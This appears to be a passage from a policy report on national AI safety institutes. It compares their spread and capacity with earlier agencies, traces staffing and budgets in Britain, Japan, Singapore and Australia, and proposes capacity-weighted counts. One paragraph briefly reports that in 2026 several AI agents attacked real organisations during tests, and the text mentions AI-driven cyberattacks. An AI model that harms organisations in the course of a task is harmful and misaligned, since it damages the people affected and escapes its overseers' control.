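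One reason may be that accreditation brings membership of the alliance and a right to take part in sessions of the UN Human Rights Council, so a government that wants those benefits has to give its institution at least some independence. But the alliance, which is made up of fellow institutions, awards an A for how well a body fits a set of principles. The grade doesn't measure how many complaints the body investigated or whether anyone in power took notice, so an independent, properly constituted institution can have an A and still be ineffective.

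### Data protection authorities

Since the 1990s, EU law has required every member state to have an authority that enforces data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, also requires states to give their authorities enough resources. The number of member states with an authority therefore reached its maximum long ago.

Counts of specialists are more revealing. After the GDPR took effect, the browser company Brave published a report on the staff of national data protection authorities. According to The Irish Times' *Data protection offices need proper resources now more than ever*, only six authorities had more than ten specialist technical investigators, and seven EU countries had just one or two. Roughly four in five member states therefore had ten or fewer to supervise the world's largest technology companies. Brave sells a privacy-focused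 browser and wanted stronger enforcement, but a headcount leaves little room for bias.

FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, had already found in 2014 that most of the authorities it studied were short of money and staff. They could not afford high-quality specialists or up-to-date technology for collecting and analysing evidence. FRA concluded that this reduced the quality and quantity of their work, limited their ability to punish violations, and in the end affected their independence.

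Eight years later, the authorities gave much the same account. The European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, published *Overview on resources made available by Member States to the Data Protection* (2022) after similar exercises in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Global Data Review reported the result in *Three quarters of data protection authorities report insufficient funding* (2022). Few public bodies report that they have enough money, so the three-quarters figure deserves less weight than the headcounts. It also doesn't show that budgets stood still. The GDPR gave the authorities much more to do, so their budgets could have grown without keeping pace.

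A legal duty to fund the authorities did not close the gap. Governments could meet the requirement to have an authority on a definite date, but how much funding and staff it needs is a matter of opinion, and the government that pays for them also decides how much is enough.

### Competition law and the people to enforce it

The best figures are for competition agencies. *Competition Law Gone Global* (Bradford, Chilton and colleagues, 2018) compiles the world's competition laws and, separately, the budgets, staff and cases of the agencies that enforce them. Canada passed the first modern competition law in 1889, and the United States followed in 1890. Another 13 countries adopted one by the end of the Second World War, 28 more during the Cold War, and 78 between 1990 and 2010, when many were moving to market economies. By 2010, 129 countries and six regional organisations had a competition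 law.

International institutions and other governments contributed to the later spread of competition laws, according to Columbia Law School's *Anu Bradford Co-Leads Groundbreaking Study of Global Competition Laws and Policy* (2019). Countries followed the European model more often than the American one, as the title of a companion study, *The Global Dominance of European Competition Law Over American Antitrust Law* (2019), indicates.

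Of the 135 jurisdictions with a competition law, 116 had a dedicated competition agency by 2010 and 19 did not. The agencies that supplied figures differed greatly.

| 2010 | United States | Median agency | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,320 | 56 | 24 to 1 |
| Budget | $288 million | $3.3 million | 87 to 1 |

The median agency had been slightly larger in 2000, with 62 staff. The median may have fallen because the dataset covers more countries in the later years and the newcomers were probably smaller, so the drop doesn't show that established agencies shrank. Similarly, a low budget may reflect a small economy with fewer mergers and cartels to police, rather than neglect. Dividing each budget by the size of the economy would give a fairer comparison, and Bradford and colleagues warn that their raw figures aren't adjusted this way.

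By their count, 1,453 Russian investigations into the abuse of a dominant market position ended in a fine or some other remedy in 2010, 89 per cent of the world total. The United States had two such cases, the European Commission four, and India and China none. Russia used competition law to control prices and brought large numbers of small cases. Ireland reported many investigations because it opened one for every complaint, including those it quickly dropped. On a simple count of cases, Russia's agency would look more than 700 times as active as the American ones. The American AI centre's reported total of evaluations has the same weakness.

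Excluding Russia and its neighbours, a few jurisdictions did most of the enforcing. Most were large and well funded, but Bulgaria, Finland, Iceland, Ireland and Namibia also rank in the top five for at least one kind of activity. Bradford and colleagues suggest that small or isolated markets are less able to rely on regulators in bigger economies to enforce for them. A small agency can evidently be active if its country has a problem that no one else will deal with.

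### How copying can relieve the pressure to improve

*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) uses the idea of "isomorphic mimicry" to explain why decades of reform left many poor countries with governments that could barely deliver basic services. In isomorphic mimicry, a government copies the outward form of an institution that works elsewhere, such as its laws, organisation chart and buildings, and wins support for doing so even though the copy doesn't do the job. The term comes from biology, where mimicry protects an edible butterfly that looks like a species birds have learned to avoid. The concept is closely related to decoupling, but focuses on how the copy affects the prospects for reform.

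Their explanation starts with how a public body earns support. It can show results, or it can show that it follows a model respected outsiders already accept. Results take years and may be embarrassing, but an agency can adopt the model immediately. If funders can't recognize good results or don't reward them, the head of an agency does as well by copying the model as by improving the service, and takes less risk. Junior staff learn to do no more than follow the rules.

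Once a country has copied the structure that everyone recommends, it is harder to ask for anything better. When the service fails, the obvious remedies are more training, another policy, or more money for the same structure, all of which are easy to defend and can be reported as progress. Pritchett and colleagues add that outsiders often give a new agency work far beyond its capacity, which they call "premature load bearing", and that the resulting failure cuts short the staff's learning.

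An international mission to restore order in the Solomon Islands after violence in the early 2000s provided a modern courthouse and jail, costing millions of dollars. The courthouse was used twice in its first year, despite a backlog of 800 cases, and magistrates seldom visited. Mozambique adopted budget laws and an information system that placed it third in Africa on the donors' own scorecard, behind South Africa and Mauritius. It averaged a B for changing its formal rules and a C for putting them into practice, and officials complained that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

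The Indian example in the same paper is more troubling because the government did more than create the appearance of reform. A 1996 survey of rural schools in several states found 48 per cent of teachers absent. A national programme then paid for more teachers, training and better buildings, and enrolment rose. When the researchers went back in 2008, their preliminary figure for absence was again 48 per cent. The programme had increased inputs without improving teacher attendance. An AI safety institute's budget and headcount are inputs in the same sense.

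The three economists and social scientists chose these illustrations from countries they knew well, and their broader statistics are rougher. They calculate that the 15 weakest states would need an average of 672 years to reach Singapore's level of capability at their past pace. The calculation uses a subjective rating, assumes each country started from nothing at independence, and extends the trend in a straight line for centuries. The result is good evidence that progress has been slow, but it doesn't reliably predict how long catching up will take.

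They accept some kinds of copying. A vaccine works the same way everywhere, so no country should have to invent its own. But they think copying fails in work that depends on staff making many decisions using their own judgement, such as teaching, policing or running a court. Testing an AI model involves both kinds of work, because an institute can install Britain's testing software but can't copy the judgement needed to interpret the results.

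### Is the form a necessary first step?

Every working institute was announced before it could do any work. A legal body has to exist before it can employ anyone, and a finance ministry needs a named recipient for the money. If form has to come first, a survey of young institutes will always find many with more form than function, and this would not be evidence of a trap.

Krause (2012), replying in *Development* to the case against mimicry, defends copying. In the late nineteenth century Japan modelled its postal system on Britain's, its police on France's and its army on Prussia's. Its leaders chose the Prussian army because it had the best reputation, without knowing exactly what made it good, and the choice served them well. Krause argues that nobody ever knows for certain why an institution works, so imitating a successful one is sensible, provided the government can adapt it afterwards.

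He thinks insincere copying can be rational too. Poor countries wrote poverty strategies in the format donors demanded because this gave them debt relief and cheap loans. He sees the danger in "institutional ventriloquism", where foreign consultants design and run a reform inside a government too fragmented to learn from it. Terence Wood raised a milder objection in Devpolicy's *Isomorphic mimicry* (2011), arguing that copied institutions may be good enough. Health and education had improved in most of the poorest countries even though measures of government quality had hardly changed.

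Krause's condition matters a great deal for AI safety institutes because most of the countries on the list are rich, have capable civil services and pay for their institutes themselves. Japan, Canada or Germany is in a much better position to adapt a British design than the Solomon Islands were to use a donated courthouse. Taken alone, this suggests that most AI safety institutes will probably avoid the trap Pritchett and colleagues describe.

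Their mechanism could still operate on a smaller scale, and the evidence on that is mixed. The Australian minister defended his institute's modest funding partly by comparing its place in government with Britain's, which is a point about the institute's form rather than its resources. But in Japan, having a weak institute seems to have increased the pressure to build a strong one. The prime minister compared it with Britain's, and it received a large one-off grant. People who want more money for a copied institute can point to the original, but whether this happens probably depends on whether anyone with influence knows how large the original is.

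### What AI safety institutes share with these agencies

The table puts the four precedents beside AI safety institutes. The measures of capacity differ, so the gaps can't be ranked.

| Agency | Spread | Main promoters | Measure of capacity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science policy agencies | UNESCO founding missions in 15 countries, mainly in the 1960s | UNESCO | Scientists in the country at the founding | Nine in Congo, 80 in Cameroon |
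| Human rights institutions | 130 reviewed by November 2022 | The UN and the institutions' alliance | Compliance with the Paris Principles | 32 per cent not fully compliant |
| EU data protection authorities | All member states, since the 1990s | EU law | Technical investigators | Ten or fewer in about four-fifths of states |
| Competition agencies | Laws in 135 jurisdictions, 1889–2010 | International institutions and governments | Budget and staff | Median budget about 1 per cent of the American one |
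| AI safety institutes | Eleven countries and the EU on the usual lists, since November 2023 | Summit hosts, above all Britain | Money, staff, compute, mandate and tests | British budget 11 to 12 times the median of five |

AI safety institutes have spread at about four a year, a pace similar to that of competition laws, which spread to nearly four countries a year between 1990 and 2010.

International meetings helped spread both science agencies and AI safety institutes. UNESCO's regional conferences gave governments a recommendation to cite at home, much as the Seoul declaration of May 2024 did. UNESCO then drafted the laws for science agencies and sent advisers. No organisation has done this on the same scale for AI safety institutes, so governments have had more freedom to adapt the model or to set up an institute in name only.

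Finnemore's test is hard to repeat for AI. It worked because countries with very different needs founded science agencies in the same years. With AI, the need arose almost everywhere at once, since people in every country could use the same new models within days. Either promotion or need could therefore explain why countries founded institutes within months of each other. Individual cases are more informative, as the timing of the announcement fits promotion in France and need in Germany.

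A recognisable template also makes adoption easy to announce. Most of the early adopters took the name "AI safety institute" unchanged. Both original institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names, so the followers that kept it are copying a name the originals no longer use. Pritchett and colleagues would call the template unnecessary. Their example is Dutch education, which gets results around the average for rich countries or slightly better with a loose system of publicly funded schools, quite unlike the large central ministry that reformers tend to recommend. By the same reasoning, a French federation of older agencies shouldn't be rated lower for looking unlike the British institute.

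Membership of an international group is a reward for both human rights bodies and AI safety institutes. The human rights alliance examines its applicants and can give them a B, so the A grade gives governments some reason to protect the independence of their human rights bodies. The Network of AI safety institutes gives no grades, so joining it gives a government no reason to increase its institute's capacity.

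### Why the gap may be harder to close this time

Data protection authorities are the closest precedent for the staff shortage at AI safety institutes. European authorities struggled to hire technical investigators even though many companies and universities employ people with the relevant skills. Far fewer people know how to test a frontier model, and developers pay them more. A science council in the 1960s could draw on whatever scientists its country had, but most countries on the AI list have few such specialists, so a larger budget may not be enough to fix the shortage.

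The cost of testing AI models doesn't shrink with the country, either. Namibia has fewer mergers to examine than the United States, so a modest competition agency may be all it needs. But a thorough test of a frontier model takes the same number of runs in any country, and a tester in Nairobi costs less than one in London but needs the same computers. An institute with 1 per cent of the leader's budget can't learn 1 per cent as much by running 1 per cent of a test. It makes more sense for a small country to borrow from larger institutes, so the small competition agencies that were active are a weak guide. They had local cartels that nobody else would pursue, and the closest equivalent for an AI safety institute is testing models in its country's own languages.

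A competition agency can also usually demand the evidence it needs, because the companies it investigates do business in its country and the law lets it ask for their documents. Most AI safety institutes have no such right to unreleased models, the evidence that matters most to them. A government could therefore build everything Pritchett and colleagues would ask for, with skilled staff who use their judgement and learn from mistakes, and still have no models to test before their public release. Its institute would look symbolic on one measure through no fault of its own. None of the four older kinds of agency depended so heavily on the goodwill of the organisations it was watching.

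The largest difference from earlier agencies may be the speed of the technology. A competition law from 1990 was still usable in 2010, and Japan had decades to adapt its Prussian-style army. A hacking test can go from unbeatable to routine between one generation of models and the next, as Britain's Zero Energy did. An institute that keeps the same staff, budget and tests for a year therefore loses capacity. This weakens the argument that a government can found an institute first and build its capacity later. If it takes three years to staff the institute, it will have to hire people for tests that nobody had designed when it made the announcement, and any tools it borrowed at the start will mostly be out of date.

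## Do institutes founded with little capacity acquire it later?

Some do, but few AI safety institutes have existed long enough to tell. Britain's began in 2023 with plenty of money and almost no technical staff, and had more than 200 people by September 2025. Japan's had about 30 people in December 2025, when the government decided to double its staff, and had 31 four months later. Australia's is only a year old, which is too new to judge. Singapore's started with capacity because the government gave the title to an existing research centre.

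### How a shell fills, and what keeps it empty

An institute founded for show still needs someone to run it. People who apply for the job tend to care about AI safety, and after they start, they ask for tools, propose tests and hire others who care about it too.

Campaigners and opposition politicians can also help an institute gain capacity by quoting the promise a minister made when announcing it. In Australia, an opinion article published in Pearls and Irritations before the 2026 federal budget used the institute's existence to argue for a much larger one.

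Once an institute has a budget, that budget also tends to grow. Finance ministries usually start from last year's figures, so enlarging an existing item is easier than creating one, and the institute now employs someone whose job is to request money. In a crisis, ministers want to act within weeks, and they can immediately fund a body that already has a director and a bank account, whereas a new one takes months to prepare.

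Other factors can keep an institute from growing. The announcement may already have satisfied its intended audience, such as guests at a summit, in which case nobody in government gains much by spending more. Good staff leave if they have no models to test, especially when developers pay better. Rival agencies may take over the work, especially in a crisis, when ministers turn to whoever already looks capable. An institute can also lose capacity it once had. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the American centre, for example, had no permanent leader and no longer published its research.

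### Evidence from older institutions

*From Ritual to Reality* (Tilcsik, 2010) is a close study of one government agency in a post-communist country. Outsiders expected the agency to divide its budget by a formal method, so its managers adopted one on paper but kept dividing the money informally. To keep up the appearance, they hired people who understood the formal method and, as it turned out, believed in it. As these recruits gained numbers and influence, the agency began to use the method in practice.

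Because Tilcsik followed the agency over time, he could trace who arrived, what they believed and what changed afterwards. His study is good evidence of how a symbolic practice can become substantive, but a single case can't show how often this happens. The agency also already had a budget and only had to divide it differently. Staff at an AI safety institute can't produce compute or access to unreleased models through commitment alone.

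A comparison of many countries is more useful for judging how often this happens. In *Conditional Decoupling* (2013), Wade Cole and Francisco Ramirez studied the effects of national human rights institutions between 1981 and 2004. They linked the institutions to less torture, killing and political imprisonment, mainly in the longer run, but not to better civil and political freedoms. So an institution that looks ineffective in its early years may still do some good later.

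Causation is hard to establish because governments choose when to found these institutions. A transition from dictatorship may lead a country both to found one and to stop torturing prisoners. Statistical controls reduce this problem but don't remove it. The study also measured abuses, not the institutions' budgets or staff, so an institution that never grew could have produced the same pattern if its effects built up slowly.

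Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui studied human rights treaties in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), using data on government repression in about 150 countries from 1976 to 1999. Ratifying a treaty was not by itself associated with better treatment of citizens, and was sometimes associated with worse treatment. Countries whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations treated people better. They call this the "paradox of empty promises", in which governments sign treaties for appearance's sake and activists then use the treaties' standards against them.

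Causation could also run the other way, since repressive governments stop their citizens from joining such organisations. And a treaty commits a government without creating an agency, so the result is better evidence about outside pressure than about how agencies grow.

Ann Hironaka makes a similar argument about the environment in *Greening the Globe* (2014). Many countries set up environment ministries and required impact assessments before they had the means or the will to enforce much. She argues that these weak structures still mattered because they gave officials, scientists and activists procedures they could use for decades. In an earlier statistical study with Evan Schofer, *The Effects of World Society on Environmental Protection Outcomes* (2005), she linked the growth of international environmental institutions to lower emissions of carbon dioxide and of the gases that damage the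 ozone layer. But treaties, ministries, public concern and cleaner technology all spread in the same decades, so it is hard to credit any one of them.

Outsiders brought about much of the change in the last two studies, and the comparison with AI is weakest on this point. A prisoner's family knows that he was tortured, and villagers can see that a river is dirty, but hardly anyone outside an AI safety institute knows which tests it failed to run, so activists have less evidence to use against it.

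### Britain: money first, then people

In its first progress report, in September 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce said that the science and technology department had only one full-time frontier AI researcher when the taskforce's chair took over that June. The taskforce had almost no technical staff at that point, but it had £100 million and the prime minister's support.

Staffing grew quickly. By February 2024, about eight months after the chair arrived, the taskforce's successor, the institute, was testing models before their release. By May 2024 the government counted more than 30 technical staff, and the institute had published its first results, on five unnamed models. In September 2025 Japan's Cabinet Office put the number of experts at 90, including professors and people who had worked at Google and OpenAI, and the target for total staff at 300. The latest figure for technical staff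 is over 100.

Growth had slowed by then. The institute's regular budget fell in 2026–27, and the government promised extra money only in October 2026.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the UK institute with drawing top technical people into government for less pay than companies offer. They also point out that its approach depends on early access to models, which it can't compel companies to give. An institute can therefore hire able staff and still become much less useful to the government if companies withhold that access.

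A change in leadership is now also testing whether Britain's institute can outlast the people who built it. Jade Leung, who helped to build its research programme, gave up her full-time posts as its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gives personal circumstances as the reason, and she remains involved as vice-chair. One such departure is not evidence of decline, but it would affect a team of ten much more than a team of 200.

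### Japan: a decision to grow, and a wait for staff

Japan's institute is the best test among the four, because it operated for almost two years with few people and little money. In *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), Japan's industry ministry (経済産業省) described the institute's staff and budget as weak since its founding in February 2024.

Other organizations did some of the safety institute's work in that time. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, the National Institute of Informatics made a dataset for checking Japanese-language output, which the safety institute supplied to other countries under its own name. NEC and other contractors built a testing tool that the safety institute also released as its own. Commissioning work is normal for a small body, but a count of the safety institute's publications would have overstated its capability.

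The Japanese government's plans changed in December 2025. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported that a draft of the first national AI plan called for the institute to double its staff "immediately" from roughly 30. On 19 December the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told ministers to aim for 200 staff, the size of Britain's institute. The ¥8.8 billion grant was already in that year's supplementary budget.

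After her coalition won a general election in February 2026, the law firm Hogan Lovells wrote in *Post Election Japan* that it expected faster action on AI policy. The Japan AI Safety Institute's headcount did not reflect this at first. The institute reported about 30 full-time and part-time staff in March, and the Cabinet Office counted 31 in April.

That headcount is less damning than it looks, because the government had only started asking ministries for secondees in mid-February and wanted them in place between April and July. No later headcount is firmly established.

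The Cabinet Office's roadmap falls short of the prime minister's aim of 200 people. It would bring the institute to 60 in fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and to 100 by fiscal 2028. Even if the institute keeps to that schedule, it will have half of the 200 about three years after Takaichi named the figure. The 13 posts for secondees would take it from 31 people to 44, and it would need 16 more recruits to reach 60.

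Secondment also weakens the mechanism that Tilcsik found. The recruits he studied changed their agency by staying and gaining influence, whereas the Japanese secondees are due to leave after one or two years. They might return to their ministries with an interest in AI testing, which would help the institute indirectly, but the institute would have to keep training replacements.

How the institute spends its new money also matters. The industry ministry's plan for one programme, running to March 2027, sets targets of one guide to AI agents, one tool for testing their risks, three public datasets, one evaluation program and a scheme for certifying AI systems. Private companies are to do most of the surveys, programming and data preparation under contract. The institute could meet every target without testing a frontier model, and the contractors might learn more from the work than its own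 staff.

Japan's AI Safety Institute shows some signs of a shift towards testing. In March 2026 it had six teams, none named for evaluation. By July it had three teams, including an "Evaluation & Research Team", according to the Japan AI Safety Institute. The Cabinet Office's roadmap has the institute build a test environment first and then examine models for dangers such as helping people make chemical and biological weapons. In October it held its first joint technical workshop with South Korea's institute, with 30 participants over two days (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*). None of this is a test of a named frontier model, but the institute is organising itself to run one.

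The institute's own account of its difficulties suggests that a supplementary budget alone won't be enough. It calls itself a "virtual organization" spread across many bodies with different rules for handling information, and says this makes quick decisions hard. Civil-service pay also limits its hiring.

### Singapore: a new title for an old centre

Singapore's government opened the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in June 2022 with S$50 million for research on trustworthy technology, and made it the country's AI safety institute in May 2024. Within about six months the centre was testing a model alongside Britain and the United States in the Network's pilot exercise, and it led much of the joint testing in 2025.

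That growth took about two and a half years from the opening of the centre, and it looks fast only if measured from when the centre got its new title. The researchers, the university and the funding were already in place by then, so Singapore is poor evidence that institutes founded with little capacity acquire it later.

The title may still have changed what the researchers did. They led tests for a network of governments, which is different from general research on digital trust, and the Network would probably have had less reason to give that role to an ordinary university centre. It is not established whether the title also brought more money or staff.

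### Australia: the first year

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), released under freedom of information, lists what officials had to do in the week of 24 November 2025: write talking points, set up a project board, plan recruitment and draw up the plan for establishing the institute. Ministers announced the institute on 25 November.

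The institute was a little more than a name, though, because the department already had people following AI risks and working with other countries' institutes. The department lacked technical staff and secure computer systems, and it expected hiring and procurement to take several months. It aimed to be able to test frontier AI in-house by 30 April 2026.

A February 2026 briefing from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave the same timetable and described four teams. One evaluates AI systems, and the others track emerging risks, advise government agencies, and manage relations with regulators. Australia was evidently building an advisory body that includes a testing team, so its total headcount, which is not yet known, will be larger than its number of testers.

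According to Charlton, the institute had a head, Kate Conroy, by July, and a research lead, Paul Salmon, was due to start that month. If Charlton is also right that the institute carried out testing in its first month of operations, Australia went from announcement to first test in at most eight months, about as long as Britain's taskforce took after its chair arrived. But the test was run with partners, so it doesn't show that the in-house capability was ready on 30 April.

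The institute's funding is secure but hardly grows. It averages A$7.45 million a year for the first four years, then rises about 6 per cent to A$7.9 million a year, with no end date. Permanent funding is valuable to a young institute because it lets the institute offer permanent jobs. There has been no confirmed increase since the campaign for more money.

### Why a lack of growth proves little so far

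In early December 2026, Britain's institute was 37 months old, Japan's 34, Singapore's 30 (counting from when it took its new title) and Australia's 12. Any institute that has not grown yet may grow later or may never grow, so statisticians would call its case censored.

Leaving them out gives badly wrong answers. In a hypothetical example, six institutes start as shells, and each eventually runs its own test of a frontier model.

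| Institute | Age today, in months | Months from founding to first test | What an observer sees today |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 4 | Tested after 4 months |
| B | 36 | 60 | No test yet |
| C | 30 | 18 | Tested after 18 months |
| D | 24 | 48 | No test yet |
| E | 12 | 30 | No test yet |
| F | 6 | 10 | No test yet |

Only A and C have run a test so far. An observer who averages their times will conclude that shells take 11 months to run one, but the average for all six is 28 months because the other four are slower. An observer who instead counts those four as failures will conclude that two-thirds of shells never run a test, although all six eventually do.

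A better method counts each institute only for the months in which it was observed. At month 4, all six were under observation and one ran a test, leaving 5/6 without one. At month 18, only B, C and D had been observed that long without a test, and one of them ran one, leaving 2/3 of that group. The estimated share still without a test after 18 months is therefore 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/9, or 56 per cent, so an estimated 44 per cent of institutes test within 18 months. The true share is half, so this estimate is much closer than the third that a simple count of A and C would give. The method can't provide estimates beyond month 36, because no institute has been observed for longer.

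It also assumes that young institutes will behave as older ones did at the same age, which is doubtful for AI. Britain's taskforce recruited when few governments wanted the same people. Later institutes have to compete with it for staff, but they can start with its software.

Few of the real institutes began with little capacity, which also makes the question hard to answer. Singapore's had capacity from the start, and Britain's had money but lacked staff. Only Japan's and Australia's began with little of either, and two cases are too few for any statistical method to estimate reliably how often such institutes acquire capacity later. Germany's institute, which has a promised second phase, may become a third case.

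### Did growth follow the founding or the scares of 2026?

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model made AI hacking urgent for governments, and over the summer several AI agents attacked real organisations during tests. If fear caused the institutes to grow, most of the growth should come after those events.

| Institute | Before the spring of 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| UK | From one frontier AI researcher in the department to more than 200 staff | Extra £120 million promised in October |
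| Japan | Decision to double staff; ¥8.8 billion grant | Revised plan in July, with more stress on hacking and frontier models |
| Singapore | Research centre, new title and leading part in joint tests | No change in money or staff established |
| Australia | Founding and long-term funding | Head in post; first tests claimed |

Most of the work to build capacity came before Mythos. Britain had built its institute by the end of 2025, and Japan and Australia had made their main funding decisions by then. According to Jiji Press' *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"*, Takaichi called the response to Mythos a "race against time" in May 2026. She had set the target of 200 five months earlier.

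The Mythos scare did affect the Japanese institute's role. The government revised its AI plan after only about six months, with Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The Cabinet Office's July version assigns the institute to evaluate AI models' hacking ability and calls for "proactive evaluation" of frontier AI to deter threats to national security. But the office's April draft had already proposed testing frontier models for misuse, so Mythos probably sped up a change that was under way.

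Institutes that grew before 2026 may not have done so automatically after being founded. Japan's went nearly two years without a large increase, and got one when it won the support of the prime minister and her party, who had their own worries about security. The party committee that asked for a bigger institute in December 2025 cited AI-driven cyberattacks as a threat that was already appearing, a month after Anthropic had reported one. An earlier, smaller scare may therefore have prompted the growth in Japan that people are tempted to attribute to Mythos.

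In Britain, Japan and Australia, funding, or a firm promise of it, came well before staff, and staff came before any independent testing. The wait was shortest in Britain, which had the most money and began hiring before other governments were recruiting. Comparison with Britain helped Japan's institute more than it has helped Australia's so far. The people making the comparison in Japan ran the government, while those in Australia were mostly outside it.

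The clearest new money after the scares went to Britain, which already had the largest institute. This fits the idea that a crisis favours institutes that are ready to expand, but it also means that fear may widen the gap between them and the rest. Japan is the next useful test. If its institute has about 60 people at the end of March 2027, the decision of December 2025 will have produced real growth, though Mythos may have made recruiting easier. If it still has about 30, neither the prime minister's order nor alarm about Mythos will have been enough to make it grow.

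## How could the spread of institutes be counted so that capacity matters?

An analyst can weight each institute by its measured capacity instead of counting them all equally. By budget, the five institutes with usable figures are equivalent to about 1.7 institutes of equal size, because Britain's has three-quarters of the money. Seven other bodies on the list have no usable budget figure, and including them with moderate guesses about their budgets raises the 1.7 to between 3.5 and a little over 4.

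### What a count of names leaves out

A diffusion count is the number of countries that have adopted an institution, each counted as one. Stanford HAI's yearly survey of AI, the *AI Index Report 2026*, lists fully operational institutes in the UK, the US, Japan, Singapore and Israel, and newly launched ones in India and France. It describes institutes in Canada, South Korea, Germany and Brazil as in development, and Kenya and Australia as Network members without an institute. The count is therefore 5, 7, 11 or 13, depending on which groups a reader includes.

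These groups are more informative than a plain list, but they don't cover budgets, staff numbers or tests. The index takes them from a 2025 list in Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. An institute qualifies as fully operational if it is functioning with "defined leadership, funding, and operational frameworks". The definition sets no minimum for funding, so Japan's institute counts the same as a British one with 32 times its budget. Some entries were also out of date when the index came out, because Canada's and South Korea's institutes were already operating and Australia had announced one.

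Official registers have the same weakness. *Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan)* (2026), an entry that an OECD analyst added to the organisation's AI policy database in July, gives the institute's host and functions, but its overview has no budget or headcount. The entry lists "conducting model evaluation studies" among the institute's activities, although the Japanese government had said less than four months earlier that the institute lacked the resources to carry out evaluations. The institute may have started evaluations since then, or the entry may describe only what it is meant to do.

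A count of institutes needs the same warning that Stanford HAI gives in its chapter on national AI strategies. The chapter's data cover what governments have published, and Stanford HAI says they should be read as "policy intent rather than actual progress".

### How a count can mislead a study

Suppose a political scientist studies 40 countries, half of which attended AI summits, to find out whether attending leads governments to found institutes. The results are as follows.

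| | Attended (20 countries) | Did not attend (20 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Founded an institute | 12 | 4 |
| Have an institute that can test a model | 3 | 3 |

Countries that attended summits were three times as likely to found an institute, so the study would find a strong effect. But attendees and non-attendees each have three institutes that can test a model, so in this example summits led to more institutes without adding testing capacity. The study would be right about which countries founded institutes, but a minister could easily cite it as evidence that summits build testing capacity.

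Counting shell institutes together with working ones also distorts studies of what institutes achieve. Six of the 16 institutes in the example can test a model. If each of those six reduced serious AI accidents in its country by 20 per cent and the other ten had no effect, the average reduction would be 7.5 per cent. A researcher who saw only that average might conclude that institutes have little effect and miss the larger effect of the six that can test models.

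Founding dates can mislead as well, because Singapore's institute, for one, is older than its name.

### Turning capacity into a score

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains how to combine several measures into one score. The analyst chooses the indicators, puts them on a common scale, weights them and combines them.

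The natural indicators of an AI safety institute's capacity are money, technical staff, compute and model access, legal mandate, and tests carried out. The example here uses only money and staff, because no other indicator has figures for more than two institutes. Leaving out compute and model access is a serious omission and probably understates Britain's lead.

Dollars and people can't be added together, so the analyst converts each amount *x* to a score *s* between 0 and 1:

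*s* = (log *x* − log *floor*) / (log *ceiling* − log *floor*)

The OECD handbook's standard method uses the lowest and highest values in the data as the floor and ceiling. With five institutes, Japan would score 0 for money just because its budget is the smallest. It is better to fix the limits in advance, here at $1 million and $100 million for money and at one and 100 people for technical staff. An institute below the floor scores 0, and one above the ceiling scores 1. At the British institute's spending per head, $1 million would pay for two or three people, about the smallest number that could be called a team.

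Logarithms make equal percentage increases count equally. Increasing a budget from $1 million to $10 million adds 0.5 to the score, and so does increasing it from $10 million to $100 million. This is reasonable if each of the first few testers makes more difference than the hundredth. But a thorough test of a frontier model costs about the same everywhere, so a critic could say logarithms give small institutes too much credit.

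Weights determine how much each indicator counts and add up to 1. The OECD calls them "essentially value judgements" and points out that equal weights are a judgement too.

The arithmetic mean is the usual way to combine *n* scores with equal weights:

*A* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the *n*th root:

*G* = (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

With the arithmetic mean, a high score on one indicator can fully make up for a low score on another. Caperna (2023) calls this "perfect (and constant) substitutability" in *Aggregation methods*, a set of JRC training slides. The geometric mean allows only partial compensation. In an example from the handbook, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and another scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the first country's geometric mean is only 2.14. Raising one of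 its low scores from 1 to 2 would increase its geometric mean by 19 per cent, while a one-point gain on any indicator would increase the second country's geometric mean by 4 per cent. With the geometric mean, a government that wants a better score therefore has a reason to improve its institute where it scores lowest.

Under the geometric mean, a single zero makes the whole score zero, because the indicator scores are multiplied together. An institute that scores 0.8 for money, 0.8 for compute and 0 for technical staff gets 0.53 under the arithmetic mean and 0 under the geometric mean. The overall zero is fair here, since nobody at the institute can run a test. It would be unfair if it came from an indicator that an institute can do without, such as legal power over developers. Including that indicator would give Britain's institute an overall score of 0, even though it has the best testing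 record in the world.

### From scores to a count

The capacity-weighted count *C* is the sum of the scores of all *N* adopters:

*C* = *S*₁ + *S*₂ + … + *S*_N

If every institute had full capacity, *C* would equal *N*. The gap between names and capacity is therefore:

*gap* = 1 − *C* / *N*

A gap of 0 means that every adopter has full capacity, and a gap of 1 means that none has any. Ten institutes that each score 0.3 together have a capacity-weighted count of 3 and a gap of 0.7.

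The count doesn't show whether capacity is concentrated in one country, because three institutes scoring 1 and seven scoring 0 would also give a count of 3. The effective number of institutes measures concentration. If *p* is each institute's share of a total, such as all the money, then:

*E* = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*_N²)

Political scientists use the same formula to count parties in a parliament, so that a tiny party barely changes the result. Five institutes with equal budgets have an effective number of 5. If their budgets are instead 80, 10, 5, 3 and 2, their shares are 0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and the squares of these shares add up to 0.6538. Dividing 1 by 0.6538 gives an effective number of about 1.5, which means the money is as concentrated as if there were one and a half equal institutes.

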